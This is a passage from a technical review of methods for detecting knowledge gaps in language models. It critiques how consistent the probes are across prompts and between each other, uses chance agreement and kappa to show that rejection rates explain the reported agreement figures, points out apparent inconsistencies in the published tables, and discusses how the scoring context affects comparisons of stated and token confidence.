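The new threshold greatly improved consistency by their main measure, as they report. However, a typo reversed 42% of the verdicts after the fix, up from 13% before it, and the rejection IoU fell for all four prompt changes. The acceptance IoU rose because the probe now accepted a fair number of questions. The old threshold had hidden the probe's instability by making it reject most questions regardless of the prompt.

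A threshold can also make a probe inconsistent without being extreme. On MMLU, AskCal rejected 31.7% of the 8B Llama's answers with the original prompt. With extra spaces, it rejected 31.8% in one random version and 7.7% in each of the other two. With typos, it rejected 33.2%, 7.8% and 8.3%, and in all three shuffles it rejected about 7%. The rates fall into two groups, most likely because the model states only a few different probabilities, as in the invented example where it wrote only 0.8 and 0.9. When the fitted threshold moves from one of these values to the next, the verdicts on about a quarter of the questions change together.

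Zhao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is not due to chance, because scores barely varied between random versions of the same change. That holds for most of their results, but this one depended on which version they used.

The classifier fitted in the Embedding method showed similar jumps. With Mistral on HellaSwag, it rejected 98.7% of the original questions, then 54%, 73% and 97% after the three shuffles. Any method fitted to a weak signal seems to risk such jumps.

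### The same F1 on different questions

Feng and colleagues and others usually judge probes by how well they find wrong answers. One common measure is *Abstain F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the probe rejects:

$$\text{Abstain F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

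On Mistral and MMLU, SelfRef had an Abstain F1 of 0.50 with the original prompt, 0.50 on average with spaces, typos and shuffling, and 0.48 with a worked example. These similar scores don't show that the probe is robust, because shuffling the options reversed its decision on about 37% of the questions. F1 stayed level because the newly rejected answers were wrong about as often as the ones they replaced.

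A score of 0.50 is also close to chance here. Mistral gets about half of the MMLU questions wrong, and SelfRef rejects 49% of its answers. Rejecting 49% at random would give an expected precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.49, for an F1 of 0.49. SelfRef had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.50.

However, SelfRef's verdicts were not random. Adding extra spaces to the prompt left 80% of them unchanged, compared with about half if they had been coin flips. The replies of "True" and "False" therefore depend on something fairly stable, but it is almost unrelated to whether Mistral's answer is right. So a probe can be reasonably consistent and still be almost useless for detecting knowledge gaps.

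Abstain F1 also favours probes that reject many answers. If half the answers are wrong, rejecting them all gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than any of the six probes scored for Mistral on MMLU with the original prompts. On HellaSwag, one of the worked examples led AskCal to reject every answer from the 8B Llama. Its F1 of 0.855 was the highest of any probe with that model and dataset under any prompt.

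Zhao and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from AskCal's F1 on Mistral and MMLU, which fell from 0.65 to 0.56 when they added an example. They say the drop suggests that the instability comes from the probe, not the model. But 0.56 is an average over four examples, which scored 0.66, 0.67, 0.62 and 0.30. Without the last of these, the average is 0.65 again. Because the drop depends on a single example, it is weak evidence about whether the probe or the model is the source of the instability.

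### Is the probe at fault, or the model?

Zhao and colleagues also argue more generally that the probes cause the inconsistency. Small changes to a prompt affect larger models less, so if the models were the cause, the probes should become steadier as models grow, and they don't. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a measure that can fall simply because a better model makes fewer mistakes for the probe to reject. It also treats each probe as separate from the model, though four of the six get their signal from what the model writes.

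Shuffling can change the answer that the probe has to judge. Suppose a model picks 1901 for the Port Ellery lighthouse with the dates in their original order and 1894 after a shuffle. A probe that accepts the first answer and rejects the second is right both times under the usage reading, because only 1901 is correct. Under the modelling reading, the probe probably should have rejected both answers, because a model that switches dates when the list is rearranged does not seem to know the date.

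Such switches are common in small models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, before and after shuffling the answer options. Shuffling changed whether the answer was right on 25–30% of the questions for small models, and on 0.5–6.2% for leading models of the time such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The small models' overall accuracy stayed about the same because they gained roughly as many right answers as they lost. A perfect detector of the small models' wrong answers would therefore have reversed its verdict on 25–30% of the questions. TokProb reversed 25% of its verdicts on Mistral. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changed answers could account for much of the probe's apparent failure.

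*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that option order could affect even frontier models, though it affected smaller ones more. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, the researchers included a control, running three frontier models several more times on one small dataset without reordering the options. For Grok 4, reordering had a larger effect than the randomness of sampling.

There is also evidence that answers change most where knowledge is weakest. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an analysis of 41 model checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, in which every option appeared equally often in every position. The method, which *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) credits to Ok and colleagues, splits a model's preference for certain letters into two factors:

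$$\text{spread of letter choices} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. *Positional skew* is the spread of letter choices among only those questions. Multiplying the two gives the overall spread, because a question with a stable answer contributes equally to every letter as the options are reordered. If a model flips on 30% of questions and the skew among them is 0.2, the overall spread is 0.06. The flip rate varied with the models' accuracy and uncertainty, while the skew varied with their preference for certain option symbols. A flip is therefore a sign of a knowledge gap, and treating it as noise discards that information.

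Zhao and colleagues came closer to this view in their preprint, writing that the model's sensitivity to shuffling greatly influences knowledge probing. In the published version, they say only that the probes' sensitivity is similar to the models'.

To separate the two causes, we would need to know how often verdicts change when the answer stays the same, which the published results don't include. Answer agreement covers only the questions that the probe accepts both times, so it leaves out every question on which the verdict changed. It can still show that consistent verdicts may be suspect too. TokProb's score of 0.97 with a worked example is the highest in the Mistral table, but the model's answers agreed on only 68% of the questions accepted both times. The probe accepted about the same questions as before, even though many of the answers had changed.

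### A problem with the agreement figures

The agreement figures for shuffled options should compare the text of the chosen options, since the letters move. For the 8B Llama on MMLU, they evidently do. TokProb's answer agreement there is 0.74, and about 69% of the answers it accepted were right in each order. Because the right answer always moved, a model that chose the same letter both times must have been wrong at least once. If 0.74 were the agreement between letters, accuracy could be at most 63%, which is below the observed 69%.

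Other agreement figures seem to come from comparing the letters of the answers rather than their content. For the 3B Llama on MMLU, agreement after shuffling the options is 0.18 with TokProb, AskCal and Embedding, but between 0.80 and 0.83 with the other three probes. The model and the question set are the same, and TokProb and NOTA accept largely the same questions. NOTA's extra option is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A value of 0.18 would be normal for letters, since a model that keeps the same answer has to change its letter when that answer moves. The 70B Llama and OLMo have similarly low values with most probes. OLMo's 0.10 with TokProb therefore doesn't show that the model changed nine answers out of ten.

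The same 3B model's HellaSwag figures also seem inconsistent. The appendix gives an average accuracy of 72% on shuffled questions that TokProb accepted both times. If that is correct, the model was right in both orders on at least 44% of them ($2 \times 0.72 - 1$). Two right answers always have the same content, so agreement should also be at least 44%, but the reported figure is 25%. The accuracy column is doubtful too, because it lists 98% for Mistral on HellaSwag questions with extra spaces, while another table shows that only about 45% of the answers TokProb accepted were right. The released code should show what each column contains. Until someone checks it, these agreement figures are poor evidence of how often shuffling changed an answer.

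### When the answer stays the same

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, designed a test that avoids the problem of changing answers. They gave 11 models open-ended factual questions with ten differently worded instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The question itself stayed the same. They used greedy decoding and kept only the answers that meant the same as the one the model gave to the default instruction. For each question they took the standard deviation of the confidence scores across those prompts, averaged it over all $N$ questions, and subtracted the result from 1:

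$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Std}_i$$

Slight changes to the prompt barely affected the scores. Averaged over the models, robustness for the probability of the answer's tokens was 0.94 on science questions and 0.95 on questions about often obscure entities. On the same two sets, it was 0.95 and 0.93 for the probability of "True", the score behind SelfRef, and 0.99 and 0.98 for stated confidence. Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier was the least robust, at 0.89 and 0.92. Larger models were slightly more robust overall, though the trend varied between methods.

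This is the best evidence here that the scores themselves are fairly steady, but the test was less demanding than that of Zhao and colleagues because it had no typos, no options to shuffle and no worked examples. A bad score can also be highly robust, since one that was always 0.9 would never change with the prompt. Wording can matter more when it expresses an attitude. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) put short critical, approving or irrelevant remarks before the prompt. These consistently raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their token probabilities. AskCal could be sensitive to such remarks even if rewording the instruction has little effect on it.

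Even small changes in a score between prompts can change the verdict. A robustness of 0.95 means that the score for a question typically varies by about 0.05 between prompts. If the probability of "True" averages 0.90, this variation makes no difference to SelfRef, which rejects below 0.50. If the probability averages 0.52 and the variation is roughly bell-shaped, SelfRef will reject about a third of the time. Many questions may be in that position, because Kadavath and colleagues found that this probability was typically close to 0.50.

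This may be why descriptions of the same work can differ so much. Xia and colleagues write in their paper that most methods achieve high robustness. Xia's doctoral thesis, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (2026), which includes the study, describes confidence estimates as "often unstable" when the prompt changes. A variation of 0.05 is small when the score is read as a probability, but large when the score is 0.02 from a probe's threshold.

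## Different probes, same model and same prompt

Two probes can disagree with each other even when each is perfectly consistent on its own. Zhao and colleagues measured *cross-probe consistency* by running all six probes on the same model with the same questions and prompt, then comparing the verdicts for each of the 15 pairs. They relied on decision consistency, the share of matching verdicts, because the harmonic mean was often close to zero.

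### From 7% to 98%

The lowest figure, which they put in their abstract, is 7%. It comes from Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, where AskCal and NOTA gave the same verdict on only 7% of the questions. On MMLU, the same two probes agreed on 54% of the questions for the same model. Other pairs varied just as widely:

| Pair | Mistral, HellaSwag | Mistral, MMLU | 3B Llama, MMLU | 8B Llama, MMLU | 70B Llama, MMLU |
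|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskCal and NOTA | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Embedding and MoreInfo | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| AskCal and Embedding | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| NOTA and MoreInfo | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| TokProb and SelfRef | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

SelfRef is the exception. In all five columns, its agreement with every other probe was between 0.44 and 0.57.

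Zhao and colleagues suggest that probes agree more when they use similar signals. They write that NOTA and MoreInfo have the highest consistency in every setup, between 0.62 and 0.89, perhaps because they work on similar principles. They suggest that Embedding agrees less with the others because it reads the model's hidden states.

Their own figures don't fit this well. NOTA and MoreInfo agreed on only 31% of the questions for the 3B Llama, among the lowest values for that model. For Mistral on HellaSwag, the highest agreement was 98%, between AskCal, which uses a number the model writes down, and Embedding, which uses the model's hidden states without asking it anything. Embedding agreed with MoreInfo on only 7% of the same questions, so its use of hidden states can hardly explain both results.

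A simpler explanation is that some probes reject almost everything and others almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low harmonic means to these "highly divergent rejection rates". The rates also constrain decision consistency, and the paper includes enough of them to calculate by how much.

### What the rejection rates allow

Suppose one probe rejects 994 of 1,000 questions and another rejects 68. At least 926 questions must then get opposite verdicts, even if the two probes rank the questions in exactly the same order. In general, if two probes reject shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the questions, their decision consistency cannot exceed

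$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - |r_1 - r_2|$$

There is also a minimum. Two probes that each reject 5% of the questions can disagree on at most 10% of them, which happens when they have no rejections in common. They therefore agree on at least 90%:

$$\text{floor} = |r_1 + r_2 - 1|$$

*Chance agreement* is the decision consistency to expect if the probes' verdicts are unrelated. Both then reject a question with probability $r_1 r_2$ and both accept it with probability $(1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)$, so

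$$p_e = r_1 r_2 + (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)$$

For the two probes that each reject 5%, chance agreement is $0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905$. Agreement of 90% would mean that they never report the same gap, even though the figure looks high.

*Cohen's kappa* is a standard way to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything lower. If the two probes agreed on 95% of the questions, kappa would be $(0.95 - 0.905)/0.095 = 0.47$.

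The formula for chance agreement also explains how often SelfRef agrees with other probes. If $r_1$ is 0.5, then $p_e$ is 0.5 whatever the other probe's rejection rate. SelfRef rejected 49% of Mistral's answers on MMLU and 48% of the 8B Llama's, so its verdicts would agree with another probe's about 50% of the time even if the two were unrelated. On HellaSwag, it rejected 77% of the 8B Llama's answers while TokProb rejected only 9.5%, and their agreement fell to 24%, compared with 28% expected by chance.

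### Mistral on HellaSwag, pair by pair

In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues report these rejection rates for Mistral on HellaSwag with the original prompt: AskCal 0.994, Embedding 0.987, TokProb 0.541, SelfRef 0.442, NOTA 0.068 and MoreInfo 0.064. They do not compare these rates with the agreement figures, but the formulas above make that easy. The table lists the pairs from lowest to highest agreement.

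| Pair | Possible range | Chance agreement | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskCal and NOTA | 0.062–0.074 | 0.073 | 0.07 |
| AskCal and MoreInfo | 0.058–0.070 | 0.069 | 0.07 |
| Embedding and MoreInfo | 0.051–0.077 | 0.075 | 0.07 |
| Embedding and NOTA | 0.055–0.081 | 0.079 | 0.08 |
| TokProb and MoreInfo | 0.395–0.523 | 0.464 | 0.43 |
| AskCal and SelfRef | 0.436–0.448 | 0.443 | 0.44 |
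| Embedding and SelfRef | 0.429–0.455 | 0.444 | 0.44 |
| TokProb and NOTA | 0.391–0.527 | 0.465 | 0.45 |
| TokProb and SelfRef | 0.017–0.901 | 0.495 | 0.49 |
| TokProb and AskCal | 0.535–0.547 | 0.541 | 0.54 |
| TokProb and Embedding | 0.528–0.554 | 0.540 | 0.54 |
| NOTA and SelfRef | 0.490–0.626 | 0.550 | 0.54 |
| MoreInfo and SelfRef | 0.494–0.622 | 0.551 | 0.57 |
| NOTA and MoreInfo | 0.868–0.996 | 0.877 | 0.88 |
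| AskCal and Embedding | 0.981–0.993 | 0.981 | 0.98 |

All 15 reported values are within 0.04 of the agreement expected by chance, so someone who knew only the six rejection rates could have predicted them fairly accurately.

AskCal and NOTA agree on 7% of the questions, close to the maximum of 7.4% that their rejection rates allow. Even if both probes had ranked the questions identically, kappa could not have exceeded 0.001. The low agreement therefore reflects AskCal's fitted threshold, which rejects nearly every answer, and is almost no evidence of whether the two probes find the same gaps. It is still a problem for anyone using these probes, since switching from NOTA to AskCal would reverse the verdict on 93% of the questions.

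High agreement can be just as uninformative. AskCal and Embedding agreed on 98% of the questions only because each rejected almost all of them. AskCal accepted six of the 1,000 questions and Embedding accepted 13. Their harmonic mean is zero, which means they accepted no question in common.

The 88% between NOTA and MoreInfo, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a shared principle, is similar. If $j$ is the share of questions that both probes reject, then

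$$p_o = 1 - r_1 - r_2 + 2j$$

The two probes had rejection rates of 0.068 and 0.064 and an agreement that rounds to 0.88, so they shared between four and eight rejections. Unrelated probes would share about four. Kappa is about 0.03, but it could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.07 because the published agreement is rounded. A weak connection is possible, but the two lists of gaps were almost entirely different. Kappa would have been 0.97 if the probe with more rejections had rejected every question that the other did.

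The most informative pairs of probes have unremarkable agreement figures. MoreInfo reported a gap on 64 questions. If its results were unrelated to TokProb's, TokProb should have rejected about 35 of these, but the 43% agreement implies that it rejected only 15 to 20. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Mistral apparently tended to ask for more information when it had given its answer a fairly high probability. We would expect the opposite if both probes detected ignorance.

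MoreInfo and SelfRef, by contrast, shared 36 to 40 rejections, compared with the 28 expected by chance. Both ask the model a follow-up question after it has answered, so this somewhat supports the idea that similar methods agree more. But the two probes agreed on only 57% of the questions overall. By decision consistency, they would rank far below AskCal and Embedding, even though those two shared no acceptances.

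### Why agreement changes between datasets and models

Rejection rates also explain most of the rise in agreement between AskCal and NOTA, from 7% on HellaSwag to 54% on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues call this a "stark contrast" that highlights the instability of the methods. The instability is in AskCal's rejection rate, which fell from 99.4% to 49.5%, while NOTA's barely changed, from 6.8% to 6.2%. As a result, the agreement expected by chance rose from 7% to 50%, and the highest possible agreement rose from 7% to 57%.

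The same thing happened within HellaSwag. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the average agreement between AskCal and NOTA rose from 7% to 26%. But AskCal rejected about 79% of the shuffled questions, and at that rate chance alone would produce 25% agreement with NOTA, so shuffling did not bring the two probes any closer to finding the same gaps.

The paper does not tabulate rejection rates for the 3B and 70B Llamas, but some can be estimated from the same-probe scores. By that estimate, the 3B model asked for more information (MoreInfo) on about two-thirds of the MMLU questions and chose "none of the above" (NOTA) on only about 9%. These rates limit the agreement between the two probes to roughly 0.4, so the reported 0.31 is unsurprising.

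On the 70B model, MoreInfo rejected barely more than 1% of the questions. When a probe accepts almost every question, its agreement with any other probe nearly equals the share the other probe accepts. NOTA and MoreInfo had the highest agreement for that model, 94%, mainly because NOTA accepted about 94% of the questions.

This weakens another part of Zhao and colleagues' case that the probes are at fault. They point out that SelfRef agrees with the other probes about half the time on both the 8B and 70B models, and conclude that bigger models do not make probes converge. But SelfRef's 52% agreement with MoreInfo on the 70B model mainly reflects the fact that SelfRef accepted about half the questions. Agreement would have been within about a point of 52% however well the two probes matched. To test whether probes converge, one would have to compare them at equal rejection rates or compare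 the scores behind their verdicts.

### Agreement figures that cannot be right

It would be natural to compute kappa for every model and dataset, but some of the published numbers contradict each other. On MMLU, NOTA rejected 6.2% of Mistral's answers and MoreInfo rejected 14.0%. They must therefore have agreed on at least 79.8% of the questions, yet the reported agreement is 74%. Two other values for Mistral on MMLU are also too low to be possible:

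| Pair, Mistral on MMLU | Rejection rates | Lowest possible agreement | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTA and MoreInfo | 0.062 and 0.140 | 0.798 | 0.74 |
| TokProb and MoreInfo | 0.232 and 0.140 | 0.628 | 0.59 |
| Embedding and NOTA | 0.630 and 0.062 | 0.308 | 0.21 |

The agreement figures and the rejection rates evidently come from different sets of verdicts. The runs may have been different, or some replies may have counted as neither accept nor reject. Either way, a precise kappa for this setup would be meaningless, even for the pairs whose values are possible.

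The 8B Llama has smaller problems. On MMLU, TokProb and NOTA must have agreed on at least 83.1% of the questions, but the reported figure is 82%. On HellaSwag, AskCal and SelfRef must have agreed on at least 57.3%, but the reported figure is 56%. Rejection rates are tabulated for four setups, and Mistral on HellaSwag is the only one where all 15 values are possible.

The 8B Llama on MMLU may provide better evidence of a link between NOTA and MoreInfo. Their reported agreement of 88% implies that both probes reject roughly a dozen of the same questions, where chance predicts five, though each also rejects about 60 questions that the other accepts. Errors elsewhere in the same set of figures make it hard to rely heavily on this result.

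Several of the results with a worked example also appear to be copies. The agreement figures for Mistral on HellaSwag with a worked example are identical to those for the 8B Llama on MMLU with the original prompt. They include 0.65 for AskCal and NOTA. But AskCal rejected over 90% of the questions in that setup and NOTA rejected under 5%, so the two cannot have agreed on more than about 14%. Both sets of worked-example figures for the 8B Llama repeat its original-prompt results, with the probes in a different order. These figures therefore can't show how a worked example affects agreement between probes.

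### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

Thresholds cause most of these difficulties, and comparing the underlying scores avoids them. *Spearman correlation*, usually written $\rho$, measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the questions. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not fall merely because one probe is more cautious than the other.

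Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores. They used three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and four tasks: short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about things that do not exist, and answers based on a supplied text. For each model and task, they calculated the correlation between every pair of scores on the same responses, then averaged the correlations across models and tasks. Some of the better scores ranked the responses very similarly, despite needing very different amounts of computation.

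Different methods can agree closely. This is partly to be expected, because many of the 46 scores are calculated from the same token probabilities, and some combine these with the similarity between sampled answers. Two scores may also correlate because both depend on the length of the response. Agnimo and colleagues recognise this possible distortion and include response length as a baseline. A high correlation shows that two scores rank the responses similarly, but not that either one measures knowledge.

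Methods that use different sources of information can disagree much more. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, a hidden-state classifier and agreement among ten sampled answers. The study tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, with 500 questions for each of 30 combinations of model and task. Across all combinations, stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two signals ($\rho = 0.086$). Those two agreed moderately with each other in most combinations.

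However, the moderate agreement is partly a result of how the classifier was trained. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether the ten sampled answers would vary more than was typical for that model and task, rather than whether an answer was right. A classifier trained to predict one probe's output should agree with that probe to some extent, so this is weaker evidence of a common underlying signal than agreement between two independently built probes would be.

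The lack of correlation with stated confidence is also easy to explain, because the scores vary too little to rank the questions as another measure would. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work by Cacioli that found the same pattern in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of their stated confidence scores were near the maximum, and the scores separated right from wrong answers little better than chance. On the same questions, classifiers trained on hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

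Ghosh and colleagues asked each model for its confidence in three formats: a number, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. The results correlated weakly at best, at 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision to answer, and −0.07 between the number and the decision. They had decided in advance that any correlation below 0.60 would count against the three formats measuring the same thing.

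The contradiction is especially clear when the model has the option to pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering scores $p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so answering is better than passing whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence, answering would score 0.7 points on average. Yet models passed in about 3,500 cases where they had stated a confidence of 90% or more, which was 26.8% of such cases. These contradictions do not depend on a fitted threshold.

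## Stated confidence against token confidence when the answer is held fixed

When a model states 90% confidence and then declines to answer, the two signals conflict, and anyone using them has to decide which to trust. Researchers have often compared stated confidence with probability-based scores, and they disagree about which is better.

### A dispute with shifting terms

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than a probability-based score. When GPT-4 gave one guess together with the probability that it was correct, the calibration error on trivia questions was 0.024, against 0.078 for the probability-based score. One exception was Claude 1 on science exam questions, where stated confidence had the higher error, 0.265 against 0.216.

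Three studies from 2024 complicated this, according to a review in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026). *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token confidence better on less common questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) found that stated and token confidence matched most closely in GPT-4.

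These studies differ in what they measured. Tian and colleagues estimated probabilities from sampled answers, so their result conflicts most directly with that of Xiong and colleagues, who also compared stated confidence with agreement among samples. Ni and colleagues used token probabilities, but their prompt also asked the model to mark its answer as certain or uncertain. Kumar and colleagues used a prompt that contained only the question, the options and the word "Answer:".

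Kim and Kang checked twelve such comparisons, covering fifteen probability-based methods. Nine of the methods took their score from a prompt that asked only for an answer, and six from a prompt that also asked about confidence. The probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so the difference in prompts alone might change which score looks better.

### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested how much the preceding text matters by keeping the answer fixed. Suppose someone asks a model when the Port Ellery lighthouse switched to electric light, this time without options. Using a prompt from Tian and colleagues, they ask for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. The model writes 1901 and 0.8. Kim and Kang then place that answer after other texts and compute its token confidence there, adjusted for length. The answer's stated confidence and whether it is right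 also stay fixed.

The experiment used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions: trivia, science exams, common misconceptions, and four MMLU subjects with the answer options removed. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, or *settings*, had 734 to 1,155 questions. The table shows the three contexts and the average results for token confidence.

| Context | Prompt | Text between the prompt and "1901" | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
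|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | the question, then "Answer:" | none | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer slot | the question alone | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Guess slot | the full request for a guess and a probability | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Only the guess slot reproduces the text after which the model originally wrote 1901.

Stated confidence never changed, so its AUROC was 0.702 throughout. This was clearly higher than the AUROC of token confidence in the bare context, but lower than that of token confidence in the guess slot. Two researchers with identical answers from the same models could therefore publish opposite conclusions about which measure is better.

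For each setting, Kim and Kang computed the gap between the two scores,

$$g = M(\text{stated}) - M(\text{token})$$

where $M$ is either AUROC or ECE. Moving from the bare context to the guess slot changed the AUROC gap by 0.189 on average, which is more than the average size of the gap in the bare context, 0.145. The ECE gap changed by 0.287, against an original size of 0.304. On each measure, the better score flipped in eight of the 20 settings, counting only those where the lead was statistically clear in both contexts. Under AUROC, another five settings flipped less clearly.

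The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same in the bare context and the guess slot because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The direction depended on how often the model was right. Mean token confidence was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the guess slot. For a model that is right 80% of the time, these means differ from its accuracy by 0.65 and 0.07. For a model that is right 30% of the time, they differ by 0.15 and 0.43. ECE cannot be smaller than these differences. In the experiment, the guess slot gave better calibration in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below. Which context makes token confidence look well calibrated can therefore depend on how hard the questions are.

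Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and was worse calibrated than token confidence in all three contexts. Tian and colleagues usually found the opposite with the same prompt, though they tested much larger models and estimated the probabilities by sampling.

### Why this is more than a change of scale

A change of scale, such as doubling or squaring every score, would have left the AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose a right answer scores 0.10 in the bare context and 0.90 in the guess slot, while a wrong answer scores 0.20 and then 0.70. No such change could produce both shifts, because the right answer moves from below the wrong one to above it.

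The rise from 0.568 to 0.757 means that, on average, at least 19 of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer changed order. Token AUROC rose in all 20 settings.

Refitting a probe's threshold therefore cannot undo the effect. Kim and Kang tested a related repair. They fitted a correction that turns token confidence into a calibrated probability, and judged the result by its *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

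$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

When each context had its own correction, the score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the guess slot, so the two still differed after the best adjustment of scale. Using the guess slot's correction in the bare context added 0.124 to the error, and using the bare context's correction in the guess slot added 0.149. A threshold fitted under one prompt could fail just as badly under another.

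### Which part of the prompt matters

The bare context and the guess slot differ in their instructions, the label before the answer, and where the answer starts. To separate the effects of these differences, Kim and Kang combined four prompts with the two labels and computed token AUROC for the same answers in all eight combinations.

| Prompt | "Answer:" | "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
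| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess makes most of the difference. The request for a probability does not improve the ranking at all, and with the "Answer:" label it makes it slightly worse. It does raise the average token confidence, from 0.663 to 0.732 with the "Guess:" label. (Asking can change other internal states too: Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that asking models to rate their mood shifted the activity associated with it.)

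A likely explanation is that a chat model given only a question tends to answer in a full sentence, such as "The lighthouse switched to electric light in 1901." The probability of "1901" as the first word is then low, whatever the model has learned about the date. An instruction to write only a short guess removes most other openings, so the probability depends more on what the model has learned. The same problem arose with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". This explanation would also account for the smaller shift in versions of the models without chat training, although those versions often ignored the requested format, and Kim and Kang had to drop many of the answers they gave.

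If that is right, the headline figures are somewhat less alarming, because the bare context is a poor baseline. With the short-guess instruction as the baseline instead, moving to the guess slot changed the ECE gap by only 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050, and no setting clearly flipped. However, reporting that a prompt left out confidence is not enough. The question alone and the short-guess instruction both leave it out, but with the same "Answer:" label they favoured different scores in four settings by ECE and three by AUROC.

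The effect was also small for most models when the questions were multiple-choice and the prompt asked for a letter. The AUROC gap changed by 0.043 on average, and the score with the higher AUROC never changed. TokProb uses the probability of a letter in much the same way, so context probably explains little of its disagreement with AskCal in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The exception among the five models was Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE gap changed by 0.343 on science questions and 0.148 on MMLU. For the other four models, the ECE gap changed by no more than 0.057.

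The models picked their answers in the guess slot, and with greedy decoding an answer naturally scores higher in the context that produced it. Kim and Kang therefore repeated the test with answers that the models gave to the short-guess instruction. Token AUROC was then highest under that instruction, at 0.775, but it was still 0.730 in the guess slot and only 0.573 in the bare context. The context in which the answer was produced has some effect, but it cannot account for most of the difference.

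The shift from the bare context to the guess slot was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, so this weakness is not limited to small models.

### Rating an answer the model did not choose

Stated confidence also depends on how it is measured. Kim and Kang chose the answers, put them after "Guess:", and let the model write only the probability. The prompt gave no information about where the answers came from.

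Confidence in a correct answer depended considerably on its wording. The trivia dataset lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. The standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so the models may give higher confidence to phrases they would have used themselves.

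Whether the answer was correct made less difference. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. It received more confidence in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. With ties counted as half, stated confidence ranked the correct answer above the wrong one 55% of the time, not much better than chance. With the alternative wording, the wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the correct one on trivia questions.

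The same kind of score had an AUROC of 0.702 in the main experiment, which compared answers to different questions. This difference could arise because stated confidence may depend more on how hard or familiar a question is than on which answer the model is rating. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the supplied wrong answers came from questions that another model had failed, and these were mostly hard. The models did not accept every answer, since they gave answers that belonged to other questions an average rating of only 0.183.

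When a model had answered wrongly, its own wrong answer received 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. This is a problem for AskCal, which is meant to detect a model's own mistakes.

### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang condense their results into a checklist for anyone comparing stated and token confidence.

| Choice | What to report |
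|---|---|
| Generating prompt | the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer |
| Scored answer | that token confidence and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer |
| Scoring context | the full prompt for reading token confidence, with the chat template and the point where the answer starts |
| Token aggregation | the rule for combining the token probabilities |
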